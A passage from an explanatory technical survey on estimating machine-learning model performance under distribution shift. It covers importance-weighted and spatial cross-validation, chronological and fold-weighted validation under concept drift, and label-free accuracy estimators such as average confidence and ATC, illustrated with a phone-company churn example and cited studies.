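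However, as the paper describes the experiment, the target classes had wider bell curves around the same centres, which changes P(Y|X). At x = 1, the probability of the positive class is 0.88 in the source and 0.62 in the widest target. If P(Y|X) stays fixed and only the inputs spread out, the best settings are roughly 40, 70 and 100. Validation with exact weights came fairly close to these, so most of the shortfall seems to come from concept drift, which weights cannot correct.

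A control variate is a remedy for large weights that adds very little bias. It uses the fact that correct weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution. If they average more than 1 in a particular sample, the sample contains too many heavily weighted records, and one can correct for the excess. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, use

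R̂_β = (1/n) Σ [w(xᵢ) Lᵢ − β (w(xᵢ) − 1)]

where β is the covariance between the weighted losses and the weights, divided by the variance of the weights.

Suppose the phone company's 1,000 validation customers happen to include 230 monthly ones instead of the expected 200. If the error rates within the groups are the usual 5% and 30%, the plain weighted error is 28.6%, although the true figure is 25%. The weights average 1.1125 and β is about 0.317, so the correction subtracts 3.6 points and gives 25%. The common shortcut of dividing the weighted losses by the sum of the weights gives 25.7%.

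Kouw and colleagues compared the plain and corrected scores as ways of choosing a regularisation setting, using 100,000 artificial datasets with 50 source records each. Over all the datasets, there was almost no difference. In the 10% of datasets with the most variable weights, the plain score led to much worse classifiers, while the corrected score did not. The corrected score was also robust on real weather-station data used to predict high-ozone days. The correction takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

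### When there is no overlap

Suppose the campaign also introduced a prepaid contract, which 30% of customers now have. None of the old customers had one, so the company has no losses for prepaid customers to reweight. If the model is right about 75% of the other customers, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 52.5% to 82.5%, depending on how often it is right about the prepaid ones.

The weighted score doesn't show that 30% of the target lies outside the source data, because it uses only old customers, whose weights are all finite. The gap does make the correct weights average 0.7 over the source data instead of 1, but dividing by the sum of the weights hides that difference.

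Formal overlap may also be insufficient. A bell curve gives every input some probability, so two bell curves always overlap. But in an example by Kouw and colleagues, the variance of the weights becomes infinite once the source's standard deviation falls to about 0.71 times the target's. The weighted score is still right on average, but its standard error is no longer meaningful.

### Mapping air pollution from 503 stations

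These methods suit environmental mapping because mapmakers know the target inputs in advance. They measure a variable at a limited number of stations, often in places chosen for convenience or special interest, and predict it everywhere else. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, describe each prediction by its environmental inputs and its distance to the nearest training station, since predictions tend to get worse further from the data.

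Their method, target-weighted cross-validation, divides each input, and the distance, into a few classes. It then adjusts the weights until the validation cases fall into each class as often as points on the map do, without estimating a density ratio. Survey statisticians call this raking. For a single input with two values, such as the type of contract, it produces the same weights as before. With several inputs, it matches each one separately and ignores how they combine, which makes the weights more stable but only approximately right.

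Weighting the validation cases cannot make up for a lack of long-distance cases if every held-out station has a close neighbour in the training data. Brenning and Suesse therefore used buffered validation, holding out one station and removing all training stations within some radius of it. By varying the radius, they got validation cases at the distances that occur on the map.

They tested this on artificial maps of a square. The quantity to predict depended on a west–east gradient and a second, patchy input, plus spatially correlated noise whose variance was four times as high in the east as in the west. They varied the strength of the trend and the range of the correlation, and repeated each simulation 100 times. In each run, they placed 200 stations at random, in ten clusters, or preferentially towards one end of the gradient. They fitted a random forest and a kriging model (a standard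 statistical method for maps) and computed the true error on a grid of 10,000 points.

Only buffered target-weighted cross-validation and buffered importance-weighted cross-validation with a classifier were nearly unbiased for all three layouts and both models. Ordinary cross-validation was much too optimistic for clustered and preferential layouts. The popular safeguard of holding out whole blocks of neighbouring stations tended to be too pessimistic because it produced too many predictions at long distances. Methods that matched only the distances worked for clustered stations but not for preferential ones, where the environmental inputs also differed.

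The basic version was a favourable test because its weights used the gradient that controlled the noise. In a harder version, Brenning and Suesse added irrelevant inputs and finer classes. The effective sample size fell from 58% to 13% of the validation cases for clustered stations and from 40% to 19% for preferential ones, but the average error of the estimates did not change. A second simulation, which used 18 environmental variables to predict where imaginary species would occur, gave similar results.

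They then applied the methods to a real map of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) across Germany, using annual means for 2018 from 503 monitoring stations. Half of the stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country. The variance of the model's errors was also three times as high in cities as in rural areas. The weighted error estimates were typically 15–35% lower than the others.

Ordinary validation was too pessimistic here, because it tested the models mostly on hard urban cases while most of the map is rural. People often assume the opposite, that a shift makes a model look better in validation than it will be in use. A team that relied on the ordinary score could reject a map that is good enough for its purpose, or pay for stations it doesn't need.

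The size of the correction is uncertain for two reasons. First, nobody has measured NO₂ at every point in Germany, so the true error is unknown, and the pessimism is Brenning and Suesse's interpretation of the gap between the estimates. Second, the effective sample size was only 63, although the buffered procedure generated 10,000 validation cases. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a root-mean-square error based on 63 cases would have a standard error of about 9%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a gap of 35%, but it could more easily explain one of 15%. The direction of the correction is more certain, because the data show that cities have too many stations and are harder to predict.

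### Splits that resemble the target

One can hold out source records that differ from the training records in the way the target records are expected to, instead of reweighting a random split. This needs no density ratio, because the score is a plain average over the held-out records, but it requires knowing what kind of change to expect.

*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle. It uses hourly data from 207 towers that measure how ecosystems exchange carbon and water with the atmosphere. Most of the towers are in North America and Europe, but scientists want predictions for the rest of the world. The benchmark tests models on later years at familiar sites, on 40 randomly chosen new sites, and on the 40 warmest sites after training only on cooler ones. For water loss from soil and plants, the best method's median error was 3.9 hundredths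 of a millimetre per hour at familiar sites, 4.7 at the randomly chosen sites and 5.6 at the warmest sites. A score from familiar sites would therefore have understated the error at the warmest sites by about 30%.

These shifts also involve some concept drift, because the towers' inputs leave out soil properties and other influences. To check for it, Fries and colleagues reweighted the test data to match the training inputs. The error in predicting water loss still exceeded the error on held-out training data by 14% for later years, 8% for random new sites and 21% for warm new sites. A split by site or year can capture some of this drift, which is an advantage over importance weighting.

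The same check shows that weights can be unreliable on real data. Fries and colleagues discarded test cases that their classifier could easily tell from training cases, and capped the largest weights. When they reweighted in the opposite direction, matching the training data to the test inputs as importance-weighted cross-validation does, the weights were large and unstable.

Fries and colleagues recommend that a validation split resemble the target, leave enough data for training and limit the dependence between training and validation data. Their default split for the warm-site test only partly resembles the target, because it holds out 20 random training sites, which are new to the model but not systematically warmer than the rest. Holding out the warmest training sites would be closer to the real task, but it would also remove the most relevant training data. They leave open how much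 a better validation set would help.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods for producing intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time, using seven engineering datasets and shifts of varying severity. In the power plant dataset, the mildest test was a random split. In the "soft" shift, hot hours were more common in the target than in the source, but both covered all temperatures. In the "hard" shift, the models learned from the coolest 75% of hours and predicted the hottest 25%. On five of the datasets, the soft shift was a pure feature shift by construction, and the hard shift had no overlap between source and target.

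With random splits, four of the methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under the hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Average coverage fell less under the soft shift, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 points below the mean. On some datasets, this subgroup was the part of the target furthest from the source. A weighted average over the whole target can hide such a group, so subgroup scores are worth reporting too.

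Lawal and colleagues also examined whether tuning a model on source data helps after a shift. They chose each model's settings using a random split of the source data, then compared the improvement on that split with the improvement on the test data. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 without a shift and 0.40 under the soft shift, but only 0.04 under the hard shift. They note that importance-weighted validation would not solve this, because the weights are unbounded where there is no overlap. They did not test a validation split along the shifting variable, such as holding out the warmest source hours. Choosing settings on such a split might work better, but it would still rely on the trend continuing beyond the source data.

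How the records are divided can affect coverage even without a shift. One of the datasets contains many measurements for each jet engine. When Lawal and colleagues put measurements from the same engine in both the training data and the data used to set the interval widths, coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 points. A company that will use its model on new engines, patients or customers should therefore keep all the records for each one in the same subset.

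Importance weights can also correct prediction intervals. Conformal prediction makes an interval wide enough to have covered, say, 95% of held-out source cases. Weighted conformal prediction, which Lawal and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and others, counts each held-out error in proportion to its importance weight and adds the new case's own weight to the total. If the weights are correct and P(Y|X) has not changed, the interval covers at least 95% of target cases on average. If the new case's weight is more than 5% of the total, the interval is infinite, which makes it useless as a prediction. In the engineering benchmark, this happened for at most 1% of cases under the soft shift when the effective sample size was above 120, but for 76% when it was 7. Using the exact weights did not reduce the number of infinite intervals, so the cause was too little relevant data, not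 errors in the weights. On the five datasets without overlap, the intervals were infinite for 98% of cases, which is reasonable. But the few finite intervals were not always reliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of these contained the true strength.

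## How should a model be validated when the relation between inputs and outputs changes?

Importance weights can correct a validation score for a new mix of customers, but not for a change in how customers behave. In the earlier example of concept drift, the model's error rate on annual customers rises from 5% to 23%. If the type of contract is the only input, every annual customer in the old data gets the same weight, so the weighted error rate within that group stays at 5%. Weights that depended on the outcome as well as the inputs could correct the error rate, but the company would need the new outcomes to calculate them.

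The company therefore needs recent labels. But even the newest labelled customers come from an earlier period than the customers the model will be applied to next, so validation under concept drift also needs an assumption about how the future resembles the recent past. For instance, the company might assume that the relation has not changed since a certain date, or that it changes only a little each month.

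### Validating in time order

The simplest method is a chronological split. The company trains the model on customers from before a chosen date and validates it on customers from after that date. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (Peleška and Šír, 2026) describes the usual version for forecasts from company databases, in which a second, later date separates the validation data from a final test set. A random split would put customers from every month in both the training and validation data, so the score would not measure how well the model predicts in a month absent from its training data.

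When labels arrive late, the newest data can't be used for validation. At the end of December, the company knows three-month outcomes only for customers whose inputs it recorded by the end of September. The delay also requires a gap between the training and validation data. If validation starts on 1 July, the training data must stop at the end of March, because the outcomes of later customers weren't yet known on 1 July. Training on June's customers would give the model information from July, August and September, which would make the score too good.

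A single split gives only one score, averaged over the whole validation period. A company that retrains its model every month cares more about the first month after training than the twelfth. Peleška and Šír propose a weighted score for this, in which a case counts for less the further its time window is from the end of training.

Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, turns the single split into a continuous process. The model predicts each new case. When the label arrives, the company adds the loss to a running average and only then trains the model on that case. The average should give recent cases more weight, because a long history can hide a change. If accuracy is 90% over 10,000 predictions and then falls to 75.6% over the next 1,000, overall accuracy is still 88.7%.

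The same process works in batches. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, applied it to 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They compared leaving the model unchanged with several ways of updating it, including retraining every year on the previous three years of loans.

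Labels always arrive after predictions in this process. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, describe it as one stream of inputs that need predictions and another of labelled pairs for training, which runs at least one step behind. If labels are slow, a buffer holds the inputs until their labels arrive. For the phone company, the running average can only include predictions that the model made at least three months ago.

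The company also has to wait until the outcomes for a whole month's customers are complete before scoring the model. If a customer leaves after two weeks, the company knows the outcome then, but it has to wait three months to know that a customer has stayed. The first outcomes to arrive are therefore all departures, and a model that predicts that everybody stays would seem to be wrong every time if it were scored on them. Rahman and Tabassum avoid this problem in their experiment by assuming that the lender knows last year's outcomes when a new year begins. A real lender may not know them, because a loan can run for years before the borrower defaults or finishes paying.

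Sliding-window cross-validation repeats the chronological split across the whole record. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, sets it out for data that arrive in T periods:

1. Train each candidate model on h consecutive periods and validate it on the m periods that follow. This is one fold.
2. Move both windows forward by one period and repeat until the end of the record, which gives K = T − h − m + 1 folds.
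3. Average each candidate's K scores.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest average loss and retrain it on the last h periods.

With ten periods, training windows of three and validation windows of two, there are six folds. Each fold simulates a deployment at an earlier date, and the average score across folds is less noisy than the score from a single split. If labels arrive late, the newest folds are unavailable. For example, if each period is a month and outcomes take three months to arrive, the model a company deploys next month will be four months away from the newest labelled data instead of one.

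The most direct method is to periodically obtain labels for a small random sample of current cases. After the concept drift, the outcomes of 100 random customers would estimate the true accuracy of 75.6% with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out the old figure of 90%. With 400 customers, the standard error would be 2.1 points. The sample has to be random because sampling only customers who complained, or cases on which the model was unsure, would give a biased estimate of accuracy.

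How much a delay weakens this method depends on the task. An expert can label a photograph today, so a team that pays for labels can get a current score for its model. The phone company can't buy its outcomes early because they haven't happened yet. But Read and Žliobaitė point out that labels for forecasts arrive automatically in time.

### How much should older folds count?

A company that validates regularly accumulates scores from many periods and must decide how much the older ones should count. Standard sliding-window cross-validation weights every fold equally. Baranovski keeps every fold but gives fold k a weight wₖ, fixed before seeing the data, and studies how the weights affect which candidate model the procedure selects.

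The analysis needs a limit on how fast the data can change. It measures change by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

This distance lies between 0 and 1. If losses lie between 0 and M, a model's expected loss under P and its expected loss under Q differ by at most M times the distance. The drift condition is

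d(Pₜ, Pᵤ) ≤ L |t − u|^α, with L > 0 and 0 < α ≤ 1

where Pₜ and Pᵤ are the joint distributions of inputs and outputs in periods t and u. Distributions from neighbouring periods must be similar, but they may grow further apart as the gap between the periods increases.

Because the condition applies to the joint distribution, it covers both feature shift and concept drift without distinguishing between them. The phone company's advertising campaign moves the joint distribution by 0.6, since the share of monthly contracts rises from 20% to 80%. The concept drift moves it by only 0.144, because the share of annual customers who leave rises by 18 points and annual customers are 80% of the total. Yet accuracy falls by similar amounts, 15 points after the campaign and 14.4 after the concept drift. The distance limits how far accuracy can fall, but we can't tell from it whether the inputs or their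 relation to the outputs changed, or how far accuracy fell within that limit.

Under this condition, Baranovski proves an upper limit on the selected model's excess risk, meaning how much higher its risk is in deployment than that of the best candidate. This leaves out the error from fitting the final model to limited data, which arises however one chooses the model. Without constants and the confidence level, the limit has the form

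Σ wₖ (Dₖ + Eₖ) + M √(Σ wₖ²) √(m log J / N)

Dₖ is the drift between fold k and both the final training window and deployment, plus any drift within the fold. Eₖ is the error from training on a limited sample in that fold. The last term is validation noise, where J is the number of candidates and N is the number of validation cases in the smallest fold.

Giving the newest folds more weight reduces the drift part, because Dₖ is smaller for them, but it increases the noise. The factor √(Σ wₖ²) ranges from 1/√K, when all folds have equal weight, to 1, when one fold has all the weight. With 100 folds, using only the newest therefore makes the noise term ten times as large as it is with equal weights. Having more cases in each period reduces the noise but not the drift, so with larger samples it is better to put more weight on recent folds. If a long record is weighted equally, most folds are so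 old that their drift terms reach the maximum possible loss, and the limit no longer guarantees anything.

Baranovski compared fold weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step back in time. Setting ρ to 1 gives equal weights, and setting it to 0 uses only the newest fold, which is an ordinary hold-out on the latest period. A half-life rule, ρ = 2^(−1/h), halves a fold's weight every h periods. For training windows of five periods, with h = 5, ρ is about 0.87.

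Baranovski simulated pure concept drift with four inputs whose distribution stayed the same while their importance for the outcome changed slowly. The first input was the best predictor in the distant past, and the fourth was the best in the last ten periods. Each of the four candidate models was a regression on one input, and each period had ten observations. As the record grew to include older history, cross-validation with equal weights came to select the first input, which was the worst choice for current data. With ρ = 0.8, the excess risk stayed low however long the record was. Using only the newest fold also kept old data out, but the excess risk was about three times as high because that fold had only ten validation cases. On a record of ten periods, the newest fold did worse than equal weights, with an excess risk of 0.066 against 0.023.

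Baranovski then used two real records, again with candidate models that each predict from a single characteristic. All the data from a period served as the population, so the true excess risk could be calculated. Cross-validation used only random samples from each period. Baranovski repeated the main comparisons 200 times.

The first record uses a national household survey of US earnings from 1975 to 2025. The models predicted the hourly wages of full-time workers from education, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, or marital status. Sex was the best single predictor until 1982, and education has been the best since 1983. With 2,000 workers per year, validating on the newest fold alone led to a switch to education almost at once. Its excess risk came mainly in 1983, when sex was still the better predictor in every validation year. The half-life rule took until 1988 to switch, and equal weights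 took until 1990. With 100 workers or fewer per year, a single validation year was too noisy, and the newest fold's excess risk was three to four times that of the half-life rule.

Choosing the weights badly raised the risk only slightly on average. Equal weights had an average risk at most 0.0019 higher than the best fixed ρ, against a total risk of about 0.28, although their excess risk reached 0.012 in 1987. With 2,000 workers per year and training windows of ten years instead of five, the choice of weights hardly mattered. It still mattered with 50 workers per year, where using the newest fold alone gave an excess risk of 0.011, compared with 0.002 for the best weights. The average also depends on the years included. Baranovski first planned to start in 1990, but moved the start to 1981 after finding when the best predictor changed, because a later start could not show how fast each method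 reacted.

The earnings record doesn't show whether concept drift caused the change. How well education predicts wages depends on how much wages differ between education levels and on how many workers have each level. More graduates in the workforce could therefore make education a better predictor overall, even if the typical wage at each level stayed the same. Baranovski's method only ranks the candidates, so it can be used without knowing whether concept drift was the cause.

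The second record covers US flight delays from January 2010 to December 2025. The characteristics were departure hour, airline, origin airport, destination airport and day of the week. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 months tested. In the other 49, another characteristic led by a small margin, usually for only a month or two. With 2,000 flights per month, equal weights selected departure hour every time. Selecting by the newest fold meant repeatedly switching to whichever characteristic had worked best in the latest month. This did worse than equal weights in every calendar month from December to June, and better only in September and October, when departure hour's summer lead was ending.

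With more data, the newest fold's excess risk came closer to that of equal weights but stayed higher. The gap was 5.6 with 250 flights per month, 1.1 with 2,000 and 0.56 with 10,000, and it was still 0.35 when Baranovski scored every fold on all the flights. Part of the loss therefore came from the latest month being misleading, which a larger sample cannot fix. Giving more weight to folds from the same calendar month did not help much either, because a characteristic that was briefly the best was best again a year later only 12% of the time.

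Recent folds work best when a change in the best model lasts and each period has enough cases to rank the candidates. Equal weights work best when changes are short-lived and there is enough data to train each fold properly. The half-life rule was never the worst of the three methods on either record, so it is a sensible default for a team that does not know which situation it is in. However, with 250 flights per month, its excess risk was 2.4 times that of the best fixed ρ.

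The theory can't be used to choose the weights for a particular record, because L and α are unknown and the noise terms alone were about 200 times the excess risk that Baranovski observed. The limit is useful mainly for showing which way the weights should move as the drift or the sample size changes. How to choose ρ from the data is still an open problem.

### How much history to use

Instead of giving old data less weight, a team can decide how far back to look and ignore everything earlier. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, study this choice for validation data. Averaging a model's losses over the last k periods introduces bias if its expected loss has changed during that time, but a larger k reduces noise. If the expected loss moves by at most Δ per period and each period has one case, the error is roughly

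kΔ + 1/√k

and the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3). If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

Δ is unknown in practice, so Han and colleagues estimate the bias from the losses. Their method compares the average loss over each window with the average losses over all shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than noise can explain, the excess counts as bias. The method then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. To compare two models, it applies the same procedure to the difference between their losses on the same cases. To choose among many models, it runs these comparisons as a knockout tournament. Han and colleagues prove that the chosen window is nearly as good as the best window in hindsight, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

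The best fixed validation window varied widely in their experiments. It was 64 weeks for estimating the weekly share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, which drifted slowly, and four months for apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly. On the Dubai data, the four-month window had a mean squared error of 0.069, compared with at least 0.091 for windows of 64 months or more. The adaptive method's error was 0.071, close to the best. On the preprints, its excess risk was about 40% above that of the best window, so a method that is "nearly as good" can still be noticeably worse.

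Some of the sharper guarantees in this work apply only to pure concept drift, because they assume that the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, drop that assumption. They choose the type of model and the length of its training history together, because a flexible model needs more data and so has to use older data. In one artificial example, the slope of the true relation moves by 0.0001 per period. Ignoring constants, the best training window is then about 100 periods for a linear model and 250 for a flexible one. If the drift is fast enough, the linear model does better even though it can't fit the true curve.

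Capponi and colleagues also prove that some of the error from using old data is unavoidable. If we know only that every past distribution lies within a total variation distance V of the current one, the worst-case error of any method includes a term proportional to V, and collecting more old records does not reduce that term.

They tested their method on monthly returns for 17 groups of US shares from 1990 to 2016, using 129 predictors. The method chose a validation window separately for each comparison between models. Its out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast of zero, was 0.049, compared with 0.043 when validating on all available history and 0.022 when validating on the last 32 months. The best fixed window was 32 months in the 1990 recession, 128 months in the 2001 recession and the full history in the 2008 recession. Old data can therefore be useful in a crisis, perhaps because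 it contains earlier crises. The adaptive method beat the best fixed window in all three recessions, but by only 0.002 in 2001 and 2008. The larger gain in 1990 comes from only five months, so the results support the claim that no fixed window is always best more strongly than the claim that the adaptive method is much better.

Age-based weights can also correct prediction intervals. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each past error a fixed weight that shrinks with its age, such as 0.99 to the power of its age, and uses the weighted errors to set the width of the interval. The importance weights in the earlier version of conformal prediction depend on the inputs and require P(Y|X) to stay the same. Age-based weights don't require a stable P(Y|X) or a density ratio, but coverage can fall below its target by up to twice the weighted average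 distance between the past distributions and the current one. In a simulation where only the relation changed, gradually, intervals with a 90% target covered 83.8% of outcomes without weights and 88.8% with them. On Australian electricity data, coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, and the intervals became about 7% wider. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which never exceeds about 200 cases with a factor of 0.99, however long the record. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage can vary a lot when the effective sample is small.

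### What old labels are worth

Old labels stay valid under pure feature shift, so discarding them wastes data, but keeping them under concept drift can mislead. Suppose the phone company knows the new mix of contracts and has the outcomes of 1,000 old customers and of the first 300 customers after a change. The table gives the accuracy it would estimate on average, with the standard error in percentage points. Where the mix has changed, the company reweights the old outcomes to match the new mix.

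| Outcomes used | After the campaign (true accuracy 75%) | After the concept drift (true accuracy 75.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old | 75% (2.6) | 90% (0.9) |
| 300 recent | 75% (2.5) | 75.6% (2.5) |
| All 1,300 | 75% (1.8) | 86.7% (0.9) |

After the campaign, a company that used only recent outcomes would still get the right answer on average. But it would have to wait three months for its first answer, whereas reweighting the old outcomes could give one as soon as the new mix was known. Even after the wait, leaving out the old outcomes would raise the standard error from 1.8 points to 2.5, which is equivalent to losing almost half of the information.

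After the concept drift, including the old outcomes makes the estimate more precise but much less accurate. The estimate from all 1,300 customers is 11 points too high, about twelve times its standard error, so a confidence interval would not reveal the error. If both kinds of change happen together, reweighting corrects only part of the error. Suppose the campaign reverses the mix and a rival also raises the share of monthly customers who leave from 30% to 45%. The reweighted old outcomes would still give an estimate of 75%, but the true accuracy would be 63%.

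A chronological split can also miss a feature shift. If the campaign starts on the day the company launches its model, the last quarter before launch still has the old mix of contracts, and validating on that quarter gives 90%. Using a more recent period would not help. The company could have avoided the mistake by reweighting its old outcomes to match the mix it expected from the campaign.

When a chronological split detects a fall in accuracy, the score alone can't show whether feature shift or concept drift caused it. In the phone company example, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 75% in a validation period after either the campaign or the concept drift. Rahman and Tabassum state that they make no assumption about the kind of shift in their loan data, and they don't need one to report yearly scores. A change in the distribution of outcomes doesn't by itself show concept drift in the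 sense of a change in P(Y|X). The phone company's campaign raised the share of customers who left from 10% to 25% without changing how either kind of customer behaved. Peleška and Šír, however, treat changes over time in the distribution of outcomes as clear evidence of concept drift.

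## Can performance be estimated without new labels?

While the phone company waits for its new customers' outcomes, it would like to estimate the model's accuracy from the labelled old records and the unlabelled new inputs. It can do this only by assuming something about how the new outcomes relate to the old data.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied when target accuracy is identifiable, meaning that only one value is compatible with the available information. They assumed that the exact source distribution of inputs and outputs and the exact target distribution of inputs are known, but assumed nothing about the classifier. Its accuracy is then identifiable if and only if these two distributions determine the target P(Y|X).

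The "if" part is easy to prove, because someone who knows the target P(X) and P(Y|X) knows the joint distribution and can calculate any classifier's accuracy from it.

For the "only if" part, suppose that the information is compatible with two target worlds, A and B. They have the same inputs, but P(Y|X) differs between them for some inputs that occur in the target. With two classes, 0 and 1, one can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever class 1 is more likely in A than in B, and 1 wherever it is less likely. At each of these inputs the classifier is wrong more often in A, so

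Error_A − Error_B = ∫ |P_A(1|x) − P_B(1|x)| pₜ(x) dx > 0

The classifier has two different accuracies, and nothing in the available information favours one over the other.

The phone company's earlier concept drift gives such a pair of worlds. The model is 90% accurate in the world where nothing has changed and 75.6% accurate in the one where the drift has happened. The old records and the new customers' inputs are the same in both, so any formula that uses only these gives the same estimate in both, however many unlabelled customers there are. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 82.8%, which is wrong by 7.2 points in either world.

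A particular classifier may happen to keep the same accuracy when P(Y|X) changes. If 10% of both annual and monthly customers now left, P(Y|X) would have changed for everyone, but the prediction that everybody stays would still be 90% accurate. But the company could not know this without the outcomes.

Pure feature shift with overlap meets the condition, because the source data determine P(Y|X) for every input that occurs in the target. Importance weighting then gives the accuracy. Without overlap, the condition fails for the inputs missing from the source data, such as the prepaid contracts. Under unrestricted concept drift, it fails for every input, so the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

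Some restricted kinds of concept drift meet the condition. Under label shift, for example, the new inputs reveal the new base rate if the classes have sufficiently different inputs. But it is hard to know which restriction applies. Garg and colleagues point out that the same data can be compatible with both pure feature shift and label shift, in which case a method that is correct for one will give wrong results if the other has occurred.

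The difference can be very large. Suppose the share of monthly contracts rises from 20% to 40%. Under pure feature shift, the model's accuracy becomes 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. Under label shift, 60% of customers who leave and 15.6% of those who stay still have monthly contracts, as in the old data. For the overall share to reach 40%, 55% of customers must leave, so a model that predicts everybody stays is right 45% of the time. The company would have to choose between 85% and 45% using what it knows about the cause of the shift.

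*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends this reasoning to prediction sets, which list several possible labels for a case. It reports that when inputs and labels can shift together freely, a label-free procedure that matches the ideal sets in one scenario compatible with the data cannot match them in every such scenario.

### Averaging the model's confidence

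Many classifiers give a probability, or confidence, with each prediction. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The average confidence of a calibrated classifier equals its accuracy, so a simple way to estimate its accuracy on new cases is to average its confidence over them.

Suppose the phone company's model gives annual customers a 95% probability of staying and monthly customers 70%. After the campaign, its average confidence is 75%, which equals its true accuracy. PCC similarly averages predicted probabilities to estimate the share of positive reviews.

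The estimator requires calibration on the target, but without target labels a team can calibrate only on the source. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The team chooses the constant using labelled validation data.

Even under pure feature shift, a model that is calibrated on the source data can be miscalibrated on the new data. Suppose the company uses a cruder model that gives every customer a 90% probability of staying. This model is perfectly calibrated on the old data, where 90% stay. After the campaign, its average confidence is still 90%, but its accuracy is 75%.

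Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition. Let S be the model's score. Under pure feature shift, a score means the same in the source and the target if and only if

Eₛ[P(Y=1|X) | S = s] = Eₜ[P(Y=1|X) | S = s]

for every score s and, with more than two classes, for every class. Cases with the same score can have different true probabilities. If the mix of cases behind a score changes, the meaning of the score changes too, unless the averages happen to agree. The cruder model puts annual and monthly customers behind a single score, so the campaign ruins its calibration. The better model gives each group its own score, so its calibration survives.

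The averages can agree even when the inputs shift a lot. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the inputs follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target, while the score and the true probability are both symmetric around zero. A score of 0.75 comes from an input of either −1 or 1, and the true probability is 0.5 for both. The score has the same error before and after the shift, so recalibrating it on the source would also correct it on the target.

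A team can check for this problem with old labels by taking cases that share a score and comparing the model's accuracy across values of the shifting inputs. For the cruder model, this would show 95% accuracy on annual customers and 70% on monthly ones. The check assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, so it can't detect concept drift.

Another estimator, difference of confidences, takes the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains that this method needs only the model's outputs. It corrects for overconfidence that is equally large in both datasets, but it does not help with the cruder model, whose average confidence never changes.

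### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a different use of confidence, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not treat the scores as probabilities. It works in two steps:

1. On labelled source validation data, find the threshold t for which the share of cases scoring below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On the unlabelled target data, use the share of cases scoring below t as the estimated error rate.

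For example, suppose a model has these confidences on ten validation cases, and is wrong on two of them:

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.55

The threshold must leave two cases below it, so 0.65 will do. On ten new cases, the confidences are

0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.75, 0.70, 0.64, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52

Four are below 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

The two errors in the validation data need not be the two cases below the threshold. ATC only requires the number of confident but wrong predictions to equal the number of unconfident but right ones. Step 1 makes these numbers equal in the source, and the estimate is correct if they are also equal in the target.

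Pure feature shift does not guarantee this, as the phone company's better model shows. Its error rate on the old data is 10%, so ATC sets the threshold to put 10% of old customers below it. These are half of the monthly customers, if ties are broken at random. After the campaign, half of the monthly customers make up 40% of all customers, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. The true accuracy is 75%, which average confidence gives exactly. A model with only two scores is an extreme case, but it shows that ATC can do worse than plain averaging when the scores are calibrated and the outcomes are noisy.

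Garg and colleagues give another case in which ATC fails. One feature completely determines the label, and ATC overestimates accuracy when that feature's range shrinks in the target. This is also a pure feature shift with overlap, because P(Y|X) has not changed and the source covers every target input. Correct importance weights would therefore give the right answer.

ATC did much better in their experiments, which mostly used neural networks that classify images. On new photographs and artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes, its estimates were off by 0.8 points on average after temperature scaling, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It was less accurate when the target contained new subgroups of the same classes. On a dataset of 17 classes of living things, its estimates were off by 4.2 points for familiar subgroups and 11.4 for new ones, compared with 10.5 and 26.1 for average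 confidence. New subgroups are a failure of overlap, so larger errors are expected under the theory.

### When a few features and the labels shift together

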